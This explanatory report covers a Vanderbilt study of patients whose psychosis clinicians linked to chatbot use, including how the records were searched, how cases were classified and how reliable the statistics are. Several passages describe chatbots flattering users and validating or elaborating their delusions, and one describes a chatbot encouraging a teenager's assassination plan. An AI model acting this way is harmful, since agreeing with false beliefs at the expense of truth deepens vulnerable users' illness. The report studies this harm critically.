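# The Vanderbilt study of chatbot use in the medical records of patients with psychosis (October 2026)

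## Psychosis, chatbots and the reason for the study

In October 2026 Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* a study of chatbot use among patients with psychosis. They reviewed 187 care episodes (recorded contacts between a patient and the medical centre) of 73 patients whose records mentioned AI, according to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a report for the Russian science magazine N + 1. They judged that chatbot use had set off or worsened the psychosis in 28 of the 73. Of those 28, 61% were experiencing psychosis for the first time, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

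### Psychosis and the first episode

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, typically through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking. It can occur in several illnesses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and drugs, severe lack of sleep and some medical conditions can also bring it on. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) summarise the current definition in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, as one or more of three core symptoms: delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. Many patients also become much less able to work, study or look after themselves.

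A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against contrary evidence. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, lists the DSM's ten themes of delusion, including persecution (others are plotting against me), grandiosity (I have a special power or mission) and reference (an ordinary event carries a message meant for me). A delusion differs from a mistake in how the person responds to correction. Someone who wrongly thinks a neighbour dislikes them may drop the idea after a friendly chat, but someone with a persecutory delusion may well take the friendliness as part of the plot.

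A person's first episode of psychosis often begins before they hold any settled false belief. Hudon and Stip draw on a tradition in psychiatry that studies how illness feels to the patient, and they describe the early change as a loss of the ordinary feeling that the world is real. The person still recognises everything, but it seems empty or dreamlike. Things around them may also take on a special relevance that they can't explain. A delusion can provide an explanation. For example, if strangers' glances suddenly seem meaningful, the idea that an agency is watching explains why.

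Sheffield, a psychologist and one of the study's investigators, told Psychiatric News that people early in psychosis may be vulnerable to chatbots because they find what is happening to them odd and confusing and are "hungry for answers". According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which appeared in August 2026, people in a first episode often ask search engines about their strange perceptions, and a chatbot can now take the search engine's place. A search engine returns pages that other people wrote for other purposes, and some of those pages may well describe psychosis, whereas a chatbot composes a reply to the question as the person framed it.

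### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text. López González explains in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the model picks up patterns in the text and uses them to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes a reply by predicting a fragment of text from the conversation so far, adding it, and repeating until the reply is complete. Each prediction draws on the user's own messages, so a person who has written for hours about hidden signals has also influenced the chatbot's replies.

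Further training enables this text predictor to hold a conversation. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues also point out that prompts and outputs appear on screen as messages and replies, as they would between two people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly had 800 million weekly users by the time Jutla and colleagues wrote.

Part of the further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and developers adjust the model to make the kind of reply people preferred more likely. But people can rate a reply highly because it is right or only because it is pleasant to read. Dolan (2025) writes in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that because the method rewards answers that make users happy, models sometimes mirror a user's beliefs back even when those beliefs are delusional. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree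 with and flatter its user at the expense of truth.

Sycophancy is more serious for someone forming a delusion than for most users, because it works against what a therapist would do. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist keeps the patient's trust while asking questions that help the patient test the belief. Hudon and Stip argue that a chatbot's steady validation instead relieves distress in the moment, and that this relief keeps the person from learning that the belief is wrong. Dolan reports a related point from the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. On one theory of psychosis, people give too much weight to evidence that confirms a belief and too little to evidence against it, and a chatbot that never disagrees adds only confirming evidence.

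Hudon and Stip also apply the stress-vulnerability model, which Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, people with an underlying vulnerability, such as a genetic predisposition or early trauma, develop psychosis when they are under more stress than they can handle. A chatbot could add to that stress by being available all night and so reducing sleep. It could also take the place of friends and relatives who would have contradicted a strange idea. Hudon and Stip present these ideas as hypotheses and do not claim to have shown causation.

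*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a June 2026 article in *BJPsych Open*, describes how the process might unfold. A person starts with ordinary tasks for work or study and comes to trust the tool. The conversations drift towards personal, philosophical or health matters, the sessions get longer, and the person discloses more. But according to the article, it is equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability drives the heavy use, which then makes the condition worse.

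The Vanderbilt researchers compared the dates of their cases with OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 because of the model's documented sycophancy. The June 2026 preprint of their study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes GPT-4o as "more sycophantic". According to Dolan, however, the critics who found the model "overly sycophantic" were objecting to an update from around May 2025, a year after the release.

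A *Guardian* report of March 2026, excerpted on Slashdot, describes the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin's review of cases reported in the press. In many of them, the chatbot had answered in mystical language and implied that the user had special spiritual importance. Such replies were especially common from a model that the *Guardian* calls "GPT 4", presumably GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Press cases are a weak basis for comparing models, though, because ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot and its models would appear most often in news stories even if all chatbots flattered users equally.

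### Where the label "AI psychosis" comes from

Østergaard raised the idea in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. He had tried ChatGPT, and his gut feeling was that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The editorial argued that chatting with it feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought the strain of this contradiction might trigger psychosis in predisposed people, particularly if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases to cite, so he made up examples. One user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and another believes they have worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet.

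In 2025, *The New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and *The Wall Street Journal* described people who, after long exchanges with ChatGPT, had come to believe that they had a cosmic role, that the chatbot was a divine guide or that those around them were conspiring. Østergaard began to hear from users and their relatives. Monthly views of his 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. The rise coincided with the GPT-4o update and a burst of news coverage. Page views measure attention, and they would have risen whether or not more people were falling ill. In a second editorial that August, he asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it.

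By then the phrase "AI psychosis" was already in use. In August 2025 the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared it with "brain rot" and "doomscrolling", other names for new habits that had caught on online. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in the same article that the field had little beyond anecdotes. In December 2025 Hudon and Stip used the phrase only as a descriptive label and wrote that they did not intend to introduce a new syndrome. Лищук credits them with proposing the name, but the *Inquirer* article is more than three months older. AI psychosis is not an official diagnosis. The Vanderbilt team uses the term for psychosis that its raters judged chatbot use to have worsened or set off. The subtitle of the team's preprint refers to "the new clinical phenomenon", which is a stronger claim than Hudon and Stip made for the term.

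Some clinicians prefer not to use the term. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that it presents AI as the cause. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis" and describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause of it. People might likewise spend long nights with a chatbot because a psychotic episode has begun.

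John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, objects to the term "AI psychosis". In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) he calls it a media label that people now attach to any case involving AI, and he worries that this draws attention away from patients whom a chatbot may really have made ill. He gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. Torous and two co-authors proposed in *The Lancet* that clinicians ask which of four roles the chatbot played in each case, and the Vanderbilt raters sorted their cases by the same roles.

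The second half of the label has also drawn criticism. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) reports that the people in the cases Morrin and his co-authors collected had delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. A person who is sure of having found a revolutionary theory, but who hears no voices and speaks coherently, does not look like the usual patient with schizophrenia. This objection is weak under the DSM definition, which requires only one core symptom and counts delusions as one. It is stronger as a warning against assuming that these people have the same illness as other patients with psychosis, or will need the same treatment. It also rests on press accounts, which the Harvard Gazette's interview with Torous criticizes for leaving out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia. Reporters could also have missed hallucinations. This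 is less of a concern for the Vanderbilt cases, because the researchers worked from clinicians' notes and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis.

### Why the Vanderbilt team turned to the records

The study grew out of what clinicians at Vanderbilt were seeing. In January 2026 *The New York Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists whose patients used chatbots. According to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), one was a Vanderbilt psychologist who had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated during long conversations with AI. Some had no earlier history of mental illness. The psychologist described patients who came to believe that a love interest was sending them secret spiritual messages, or that dead relatives were reaching them through digital signals.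 Becker's does not name the psychologist, but Sheffield discusses her interview with the *Times* on this subject in *Can AI Bots Cause Delusions?*, from the podcast Shrinks Rap.

Seven patients in one practice are enough to alarm a clinician, but they cannot show how common the problem is. Sheffield is also more likely than most psychologists to see such patients because she specialises in psychotic and delusional disorders. Torous, by contrast, expected a surge of patients at his hospital in Boston after reading the news stories, but it never came.

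Published research could not settle the question. Clinicians had begun to publish reports on single patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), for example, described a case of new psychosis at the University of California, San Francisco. Other researchers had sent chatbots invented messages from simulated users and graded the replies. The scoping review of August 2026 found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual and the seventh was one of these simulations, so none was a study of patients.

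Unlike single cases and simulations, a large hospital's records include a total number of patients from which to calculate a rate. Vanderbilt had given mental health care to 215,712 people since 1 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. The team wanted to learn how many of them had psychosis that chatbot use had made worse, and what those patients had in common.

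## How the researchers searched and sorted the records

The Vanderbilt team searched patients' notes for words connected with AI, discarded the irrelevant matches and read the rest. They searched the notes because AI psychosis has no diagnostic code. Electronic health records store information such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions in fixed fields that a computer can count, but a patient's chatbot use appears, if at all, in the free text that a doctor, nurse or psychologist writes after seeing the patient.

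### From 578,000 care episodes to 187

The search covered everyone who had received mental health care at the medical centre since December 2022. According to Лищук, these 215,712 patients had more than 578,000 care episodes by April 2026, or about 2.7 each. The Russian word Лищук uses for "episode" usually means a hospital admission, but the total presumably includes outpatient visits, because one medical centre could hardly admit so many psychiatric patients in forty months.

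The abstract of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the June 2026 preprint, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples of the team's keywords. The full list is not in the abstract, and neither Лищук nor Psychiatric News gives it. "AI" is harder to search for than "ChatGPT" because doctors also use "AI" as shorthand for aortic insufficiency (a leaking heart valve) and adrenal insufficiency (a shortage of certain hormones). A note might also mention AI because software helped to write it. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a 2026 proof-of-concept study, compared AI-written psychiatric reports with reports written by people. The search could also miss relevant notes. If a clinician wrote only that a patient "talks to Gemini all night", the search would not find the note unless "Gemini" was on the list.

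In the preprint's abstract, 53.6% is the share of patients with AI psychosis for whom "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword. Лищук reports the same percentage as the share of cases in which patients used ChatGPT, and describes it as the chatbot they used most often. Some of the other patients may also have used ChatGPT, if their clinicians wrote only "AI" or "chatbot".

After the search, the team discarded records that were unrelated to AI and records in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. The second rule would exclude, for example, a patient with depression who became suicidal after long conversations with a chatbot but never lost touch with reality. Patients did not need a settled diagnosis such as schizophrenia, and some of those who remained had unspecified psychosis, a diagnosis clinicians can use when they do not yet know which illness is responsible.

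| Stage | Care episodes | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health care at Vanderbilt, December 2022 to April 2026 | more than 578,000 | 215,712 |
| Notes containing an AI keyword | not reported | not reported |
| Notes about AI, with psychosis in the primary diagnosis | 187 | 73 |

About one patient in 3,000 remained. Without the figures for the middle row, readers cannot tell how many matches were false and how many concerned patients with other diagnoses. The abstract and the two news reports also omit the number of patients with psychosis among the 215,712, which would be useful for calculating a rate.

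The preprint and the published article seem to differ on when the search ended. The preprint's abstract gives 1 April 2026, while Psychiatric News, reporting on the article, gives 15 April. Both versions have the same number of patients and the same three group sizes. The team may have extended the search by two weeks and found nobody new, which would not be surprising, because 73 patients in forty months is fewer than two a month. One of the dates could also be a mistake. The total of 215,712 patients appears in coverage of the published article but not in the preprint's abstract. The *JAMA Psychiatry* version also no longer has the subtitle about a "new clinical phenomenon".

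### The three groups

Three raters read the notes and placed each of the 73 patients in one of three groups, based on whether the record showed that the patient had used a chatbot and, if so, whether that use had made the psychosis worse. The examples below use invented patients.

The raters put 28 patients in the AI psychosis group. In an invented example, a student has hardly slept for a week and suspects that his lecturers are hiding messages in their slides. He shows the slides to ChatGPT, which agrees that the pattern is striking. His clinician writes in the record that he became certain after these conversations and stopped attending classes.

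The researchers put another 17 patients in the neutral use group. A hypothetical example is a woman who has had schizophrenia for years and whose psychologist notes that she has started to cook again and gets recipes from ChatGPT. Her record mentions both psychosis and a chatbot, but nothing in it links the two.

The remaining 28 patients had AI-related delusional content. A man in this group might believe that the government has put an AI in his dental filling to read his thoughts. AI is central to his delusion, but his record contains no sign that he has used a chatbot. His clinicians may not have asked, so he could still have used one.

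Delusions like this man's are much older than chatbots. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous points out that patients often believe the radio or television is talking to them, yet nobody concludes that television causes psychosis. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) cite earlier research which found that people may use the technology of their day to explain experiences they do not understand. They suggest that chatbots may have caused a shift from delusions about a technology to delusions that a person builds by interacting with it. The Vanderbilt team made a similar distinction, placing patients who only had beliefs about AI in a different group from those whose conversations with it seemed to have done harm.

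According to Лищук, the neutral use and AI-related delusional content groups served only as comparisons. The team used them to examine how patients with AI psychosis differed from other patients with psychosis whose notes also mentioned AI.

The raters read care episodes, about 2.6 per patient, but the groups consist of patients. Over three years, one patient could easily ask ChatGPT for recipes and later come to believe that it was sending warnings. That patient presumably belongs in the AI psychosis group, but neither the abstract nor the news reports explain how the raters handled mixed records.

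### The check for a first episode

The team also went back through the records to find out whether chatbot use was part of a patient's first psychotic episode. According to Лищук, they looked for the first time the patient arrived with psychotic symptoms. They then checked whether the clinicians had documented chatbot use on that occasion.

If the invented student had never had psychotic symptoms before, and the clinician who first saw him recorded his conversations with ChatGPT, his case would count as a first episode. Suppose instead that he had first come to the hospital in 2023 with similar fears and no mention of a chatbot, recovered, and returned in 2025 after ChatGPT agreed with him about the slides. He would still belong to the AI psychosis group, but the chatbot use would be part of a later episode.

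This description cannot apply literally to patients with AI-related delusional content, because by definition their records show no chatbot use. Yet Psychiatric News reports that 29% of them were in a first episode. The team may have checked whether these patients already had the delusion about AI when they first sought help, or only whether the episode was their first. The comparison between the groups depends partly on which of these they checked.

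### The four roles and where they come from

For each patient with AI psychosis, the raters also classified the chatbot's role as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. The preprint's abstract calls these categories "a-priori", meaning the team chose them before reading the notes.

The team very probably took its roles from the typology that Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, a member of a patient advisory board at Harvard, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The preprint's abstract does not credit them, and neither do Лищук and Psychiatric News, but the names of the roles match. Lehrer (2026), in the blog post *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, summarises the typology's co-author role as "iteratively developing harmful narratives with the user", and Лищук defines the Vanderbilt category in almost the same words.

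Flathers, Roux and Torous started from the view that "AI psychosis" covers several different things. Torous distinguishes them partly by asking what would happen without the chatbot. In his example, a person who is developing schizophrenia and believes a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably become ill without it. If someone who was unlikely ever to become psychotic did so after using a chatbot, the chatbot may have been the cause. Torous would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis.

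Augustin and colleagues add that the two kinds of case may involve different psychological processes. In the amplifier role, a chatbot acts on weaknesses already linked to psychosis, such as a tendency to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. For previously healthy people, they consider conspiracy beliefs and recruitment into cults a better comparison, because in both a person gradually loses contact with anyone who disagrees. They hypothesize that the two kinds of case will develop differently and need different treatment.

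The Vanderbilt definitions, as Лищук reports them, are close to the ones Torous gave in his interview, but they are not identical.

| Role | Vanderbilt study | Torous |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | Triggers psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas | Worsens symptoms in a patient with a documented history of psychosis or delusions |
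| Co-author | Develops harmful narratives with the user through repeated exchanges | Encourages risky actions through narratives that evolve over time |
| Object | Becomes the focus of delusional beliefs | Becomes the focus of a delusional belief system, for example when the user thinks it is sentient |

The definitions of the amplifier differ most. A person in a first episode has no earlier psychosis on record, so under Torous's wording a chatbot could hardly be that person's amplifier. But of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in a first episode and the Vanderbilt raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier for 18, so at least seven were in both groups. The raters must therefore have used a broader definition. For the patients in both groups, the "existing" symptoms must have begun earlier in the same episode or in the period before it, when a person may be suspicious or confused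 without being fully psychotic. Lehrer's summary of the typology includes these early symptoms, which psychiatrists call prodromal.

In another respect the Vanderbilt definition is narrower, because it requires that the chatbot reinforce distorted ideas. Torous describes a patient who is managing an established illness well until a chatbot keeps the patient up all night with a pretend romance. The patient sleeps less and withdraws from other people. Torous calls the chatbot an amplifier, though it may never have agreed with a distorted idea.

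### One invented note, four possible roles

The following note is invented, but it contains the kind of information that a clinician might record at a first appointment.

> The patient is a 26-year-old man with no previous psychiatric care. His sister reports that he had slept badly for three weeks and felt that strangers were looking at him. He then began talking to ChatGPT, often until dawn. After a month, he believes that a data company is testing him, and that ChatGPT is conscious and is secretly warning him. He has left his job and written to the company to demand that it release ChatGPT.

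A rater could call the chatbot a catalyst, because the man had never needed psychiatric care and had no delusion until he started the conversations. But his sister's account also supports calling it an amplifier, because he was sleeping poorly and felt watched before then. The choice depends on whether three weeks of unease count as symptoms. If his sister had not come to the appointment, the note might not mention the unease, and the chatbot would look much more like a catalyst.

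Augustin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the published cases. Most lack a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether a person had a new psychosis, a worsening of an undiagnosed illness or unusual beliefs that fell short of a delusion. Torous thinks a chatbot could act as a catalyst but that this is very hard to prove.

The co-author role is also plausible, since the story about the company took shape over a month of conversations. If the man came up with the company and ChatGPT merely agreed, it was an amplifier, but if ChatGPT suggested the company, it was a co-author. The note does not make clear who contributed what, and a clinician who has not seen the chat history may be unable to tell.

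Even with a transcript, it can be hard to separate reinforcing a delusion from adding to it, because a chatbot can do both in a single reply. Augustin and colleagues discuss a case from press reports in which a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT praised his "great eye", which reinforced his existing suspicion. It then claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which gave him new material for the delusion.

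Torous's definition of a co-author also involves risky action, while the Vanderbilt definition requires only a harmful narrative. Torous's example is a British teenager who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin and encouraged him to carry out the plan. Under Torous's definition, a rater would have to decide whether leaving a job and writing a letter are risky enough.

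Finally, the man believes ChatGPT is conscious, which makes it an object of his delusion. This role can easily overlap with the others. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to a simulated user, treated the AI as both a trusted conversation partner and an object of the user's delusions.

The object role also fits poorly with the definition of the AI psychosis group, in which the raters were supposed to include only patients whose chatbot use had set off or worsened their psychosis. Torous's patient with schizophrenia, who would probably fall ill anyway, shows that a chatbot can be the object of a delusion without making the illness worse. The chatbot's role was "object" for six of the 28 patients. If the raters applied the definition strictly, they must have seen evidence in all six that chatbot use had set off or worsened the psychosis, as well as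 a delusion about the chatbot.

The four totals add up to 28, so the raters seem to have given each patient only one role, although the roles overlap. They may have chosen the role that seemed most important, but neither the abstract nor the news reports include a rule for choosing.

### How far the raters agreed

Researchers usually have several people make such difficult judgements independently and report how often the raters agree. The Vanderbilt study had three raters, but the preprint's abstract contains no measure of agreement, and neither Лищук nor Psychiatric News reports one. They also do not explain whether all three raters read every note or how they resolved disagreements. Psychiatric News lists among the study's limitations that the rating system "is not clinically validated".

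A simple percentage would not be enough, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is high when one category is much more common than the rest, as the amplifier role was here. Suppose two raters ignored the notes and assigned roles at random in the study's reported proportions: 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and one co-author. They would agree on about 47% of patients. If two real raters agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.62. Related measures extend the calculation to three raters.

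In the study of AI-written psychiatric reports, for example, raters agreed on 96% of judgements on average, with a mean kappa of 0.80. For the Vanderbilt study, separate agreement figures for the groups and the roles would be most useful. Raters can often see in the text whether a patient used a chatbot, but to tell a catalyst from an amplifier they have to infer from a few lines what the patient was like before the conversations began.

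## What the records of the 73 patients showed

The 73 patients ranged in age from 17 to 81, with a median of 32, according to Лищук. Forty-eight (65.8%) were men. The study's figures are easy to confuse because the same numbers recur. The AI psychosis group and the group with AI-related delusional content each had 28 patients. The neutral use group had 17 patients, and the AI psychosis group included 17 first episodes.

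### One patient in 7,700

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt, or about 1 in 7,700. With so few cases, chance has a noticeable effect on the rate. A count of 28 is compatible with a long-run average of about 19 to 40 cases per forty months, or a rate between 1 in 11,600 and 1 in 5,300. This range accounts only for chance, not for cases that clinicians never recorded.

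The psychiatrist Iris Sommer, who was not involved in the study, found the number of cases surprisingly low and advised caution with the term "AI psychosis". Lee's Korean blog post *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026) includes her reaction and some figures missing from the other reports.

The percentage is much larger among the 45 patients whose records showed chatbot use. The raters saw harm in 62% of them (28 with AI psychosis, against 17 with neutral use). This is not the risk that a person with psychosis runs by using a chatbot, because the 45 probably leave out many patients who used one without harm. A clinician has a strong reason to write down that a patient's delusions are growing in nightly conversations with ChatGPT, but hardly any reason to write down that the patient used it for a recipe.

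### First episodes

The clearest difference between the groups was in how many patients were experiencing psychosis for the first time.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode | Share | Approximate 95% interval | p-value, compared with AI psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 42 to 76% | – |
| Neutral use | 17 | 3 | 17.6% | 6 to 41% | 0.006 |
| AI-related delusional content | 28 | 8 | 28.6% | 15 to 47% | 0.03 |

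The percentages and p-values come from Лищук, who does not give the counts for the two comparison groups. Three and eight are the only whole numbers that match the percentages. Eight of 28 is 28.57%, which Лищук and Lee give as 28.5% and Psychiatric News rounds to 29%.

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. The comparison with neutral use involved groups of 28 and 17 patients, and 20 of the 45 were in a first episode. If 45 cards, 20 of them marked, were shuffled and dealt into piles of 28 and 17, the smaller pile would get seven or eight marked cards on average. In the study, the smaller group had three first-episode patients. A deal at least as unlikely as that would come up about six times in a thousand, so p = 0.006.

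This calculation, known as Fisher's exact test, gives 0.006 for neutral use and 0.03 for AI-related delusional content when applied to the counts in the table. These match the reported values, so three and eight are very likely the right counts.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.006 does not mean there is a 0.6% chance that the groups are really alike, because that chance also depends on how plausible a difference was before the study. A small p-value also does not rule out bias in how the patients entered the groups, because the calculation accounts only for chance.

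The comparison with AI-related delusional content is fragile. If one of the 17 first-episode patients with AI psychosis had actually been in a later episode, its p-value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.06 and no longer be statistically significant. The p-value for the comparison with neutral use would remain significant, at about 0.01. One such mistake is quite possible, because a patient may have had an earlier episode that was treated at another hospital or not treated at all.

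The 95% intervals in the table show how imprecise the percentages are. Each gives the range of underlying shares reasonably compatible with the count, if the patients are treated as a random sample of similar patients. These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups. For AI psychosis, the share in a first episode could be anywhere from a little under half to three quarters. That share was 43 percentage points higher than for neutral use (interval about 13 to 62) and 32 points higher than for AI-related delusional content (interval about 6 to 53). The study therefore gives good reason to think that first episodes were more common in the AI psychosis group, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

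The study found that most patients with AI psychosis were in a first episode. The headline in Psychiatric News, "AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode", is instead about the share of first-episode patients who have AI psychosis. The headline is true among the 73 patients, since 17 of the 28 first-episode patients had AI psychosis, compared with 11 of the other 45. But the 73 are only those whose notes mentioned AI. Comparing all first-episode patients with all other patients with psychosis would require knowing how many of each Vanderbilt treated, and none of the reports includes those numbers. If, for example, it treated 1,000 people in a first episode, the 17 would be 1.7% of them.

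### Age, diagnosis and psychiatric history

Patients with AI psychosis were also younger (p = 0.02). Lee gives their median age as 27.5. The median for all 73 patients was 32, so the median for the other two groups together must have been at least 32. The proportion of men was similar. The AI psychosis group had 19 men out of 28 (67.9%), which leaves 29 out of 45 (64.4%) in the other two groups.

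Diagnoses of unspecified psychosis were also more common in the AI psychosis group (p = 0.03), though Лищук does not give the number of patients. This would be expected in a group with many first episodes. Clinicians using the DSM, for example, can diagnose schizophrenia only when signs of the illness have lasted at least six months, and many people seeing a psychiatrist for the first time have not been ill that long. First episodes also tend to happen to young people. So the three differences may all have the same explanation, that the patients with AI psychosis were at an earlier stage of illness.

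The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in past psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts. This is weak evidence that the groups were alike in these respects, because a study with 28 patients in each of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 40 percentage points or more, such as 30% against 70%. It could easily miss a difference half that size.

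The result for hospital stays and prescriptions is also a little surprising, because people in a first episode should have had less psychiatric treatment than people who have been ill for years. Some first-episode patients may have been treated earlier for depression or anxiety, or the team may have counted treatment during the current episode. Without the percentages for each group, it is impossible to tell whether the groups had similar histories or were too small to show a difference.

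Лищук describes seven comparisons: two for first episodes and one each for age, diagnosis, hospital stays, prescriptions and suicide attempts. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. With seven independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.007. Only the comparison of first episodes between AI psychosis and neutral use falls below that. But the correction is strict, and four results below 0.05 out of seven would be a lot for luck alone, even allowing for the overlap between age, diagnosis and first episodes.

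### The role of the chatbot

The raters classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, as the object of the delusion in six, and as a catalyst in three. The sources give the same counts for these categories but differ on the remaining patient.

Лищук and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026, *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику*) report that the chatbot was a co-author in one case. But 刘 (2026, *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*) reports that it was a co-author in none and that one patient fitted none of the four roles. Lee also reports no co-author cases and one unclassified patient.

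| Role | Russian reports | Chinese and Korean reports | Share of 28 | Share printed in the Russian reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 18 | 18 | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| Object | 6 | 6 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Catalyst | 3 | 3 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Co-author | 1 | 0 | 3.6% or 0% | 4.6% |
| None of the four | – | 1 | 0% or 3.6% | – |

Two percentages in the Russian reports are wrong. Eighteen of 28 is 64.3%, as *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports, so the 63.4% probably has two digits swapped. One of 28 is 3.6%, not 4.6%. Kommersant published its article five days after Лищук's and has both errors, so it probably took its figures from him and is not independent support for the co-author case.

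The version with no co-author is more likely to be right. A journalist who knew of four roles, and knew that the first three accounted for 27 of the 28 patients, could easily assume that the last patient belonged to the fourth. It is harder to see why anyone would make up a patient who fitted none of them. Psychiatric News mentions only the first three roles, so it does not settle the matter.

The raters almost never saw a chatbot as a co-author, but this does not show that such cases are rare. Even with none in 28, the true share among similar patients could be as high as about 12%. Raters who had only clinicians' notes could also have missed some cases.

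The catalyst count is the most relevant figure for the fear that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Three patients out of 215,712 is about 1 in 72,000. Even if all three were among the 17 patients in a first episode, the chatbot had another role, or none of the four, in the other 14. In the raters' judgement, the chatbot did not set off the illness in most of the first-episode patients.

These shares are as imprecise as those for first episodes. The 95% interval is about 46 to 79% for amplifiers and about 4 to 27% for catalysts. Amplifiers clearly outnumbered catalysts, but the sixfold difference that Lee points out is uncertain because there were only three catalyst cases.

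### ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4o

"ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (53.6%), though some of the other 13 may have used it too.

According to Psychiatric News, 24 of the 28 cases (85.7%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connected this with the model's sycophancy. About 23 of the 40 months that the search covered came after the release, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in that period if they had been spread evenly over time. Instead, the rate rose from about one case every four months (four in 17 months) to about one a month (24 in 23 months). Chance is a poor explanation for this increase, because with an even spread, 24 or more cases would fall after the release only about once in a thousand times.

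But chatbot use also grew over the same period, and from 2025 clinicians were reading about AI psychosis in the news and may have started to ask about it. A monthly breakdown would help, because a jump soon after May 2024 would point towards the model, while a steady climb would fit growing use. The reports give only the totals before and after the release.

The records also don't show which model each patient used. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for at most 15 patients, so at least nine of the 24 later cases matched a different keyword, and those patients could have been using another company's chatbot. Even patients who used ChatGPT after May 2024 may not have used GPT-4o, because OpenAI offered several models.

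### How the researchers interpret the results

The preprint's abstract concludes that AI psychosis is "an infrequent but real phenomenon observed in clinical practice" and that AI most often made an existing condition worse by reinforcing distorted ideas. The counts support "infrequent", at least in what clinicians wrote down, and the 18 cases rated as amplifiers support the second point to the extent that the raters' judgments are reliable. "Real" is more ambiguous. The study shows that clinicians recorded such cases and that raters could identify them, but Sheffield said, according to Lee, that the study cannot establish whether AI use causes or worsens psychosis.

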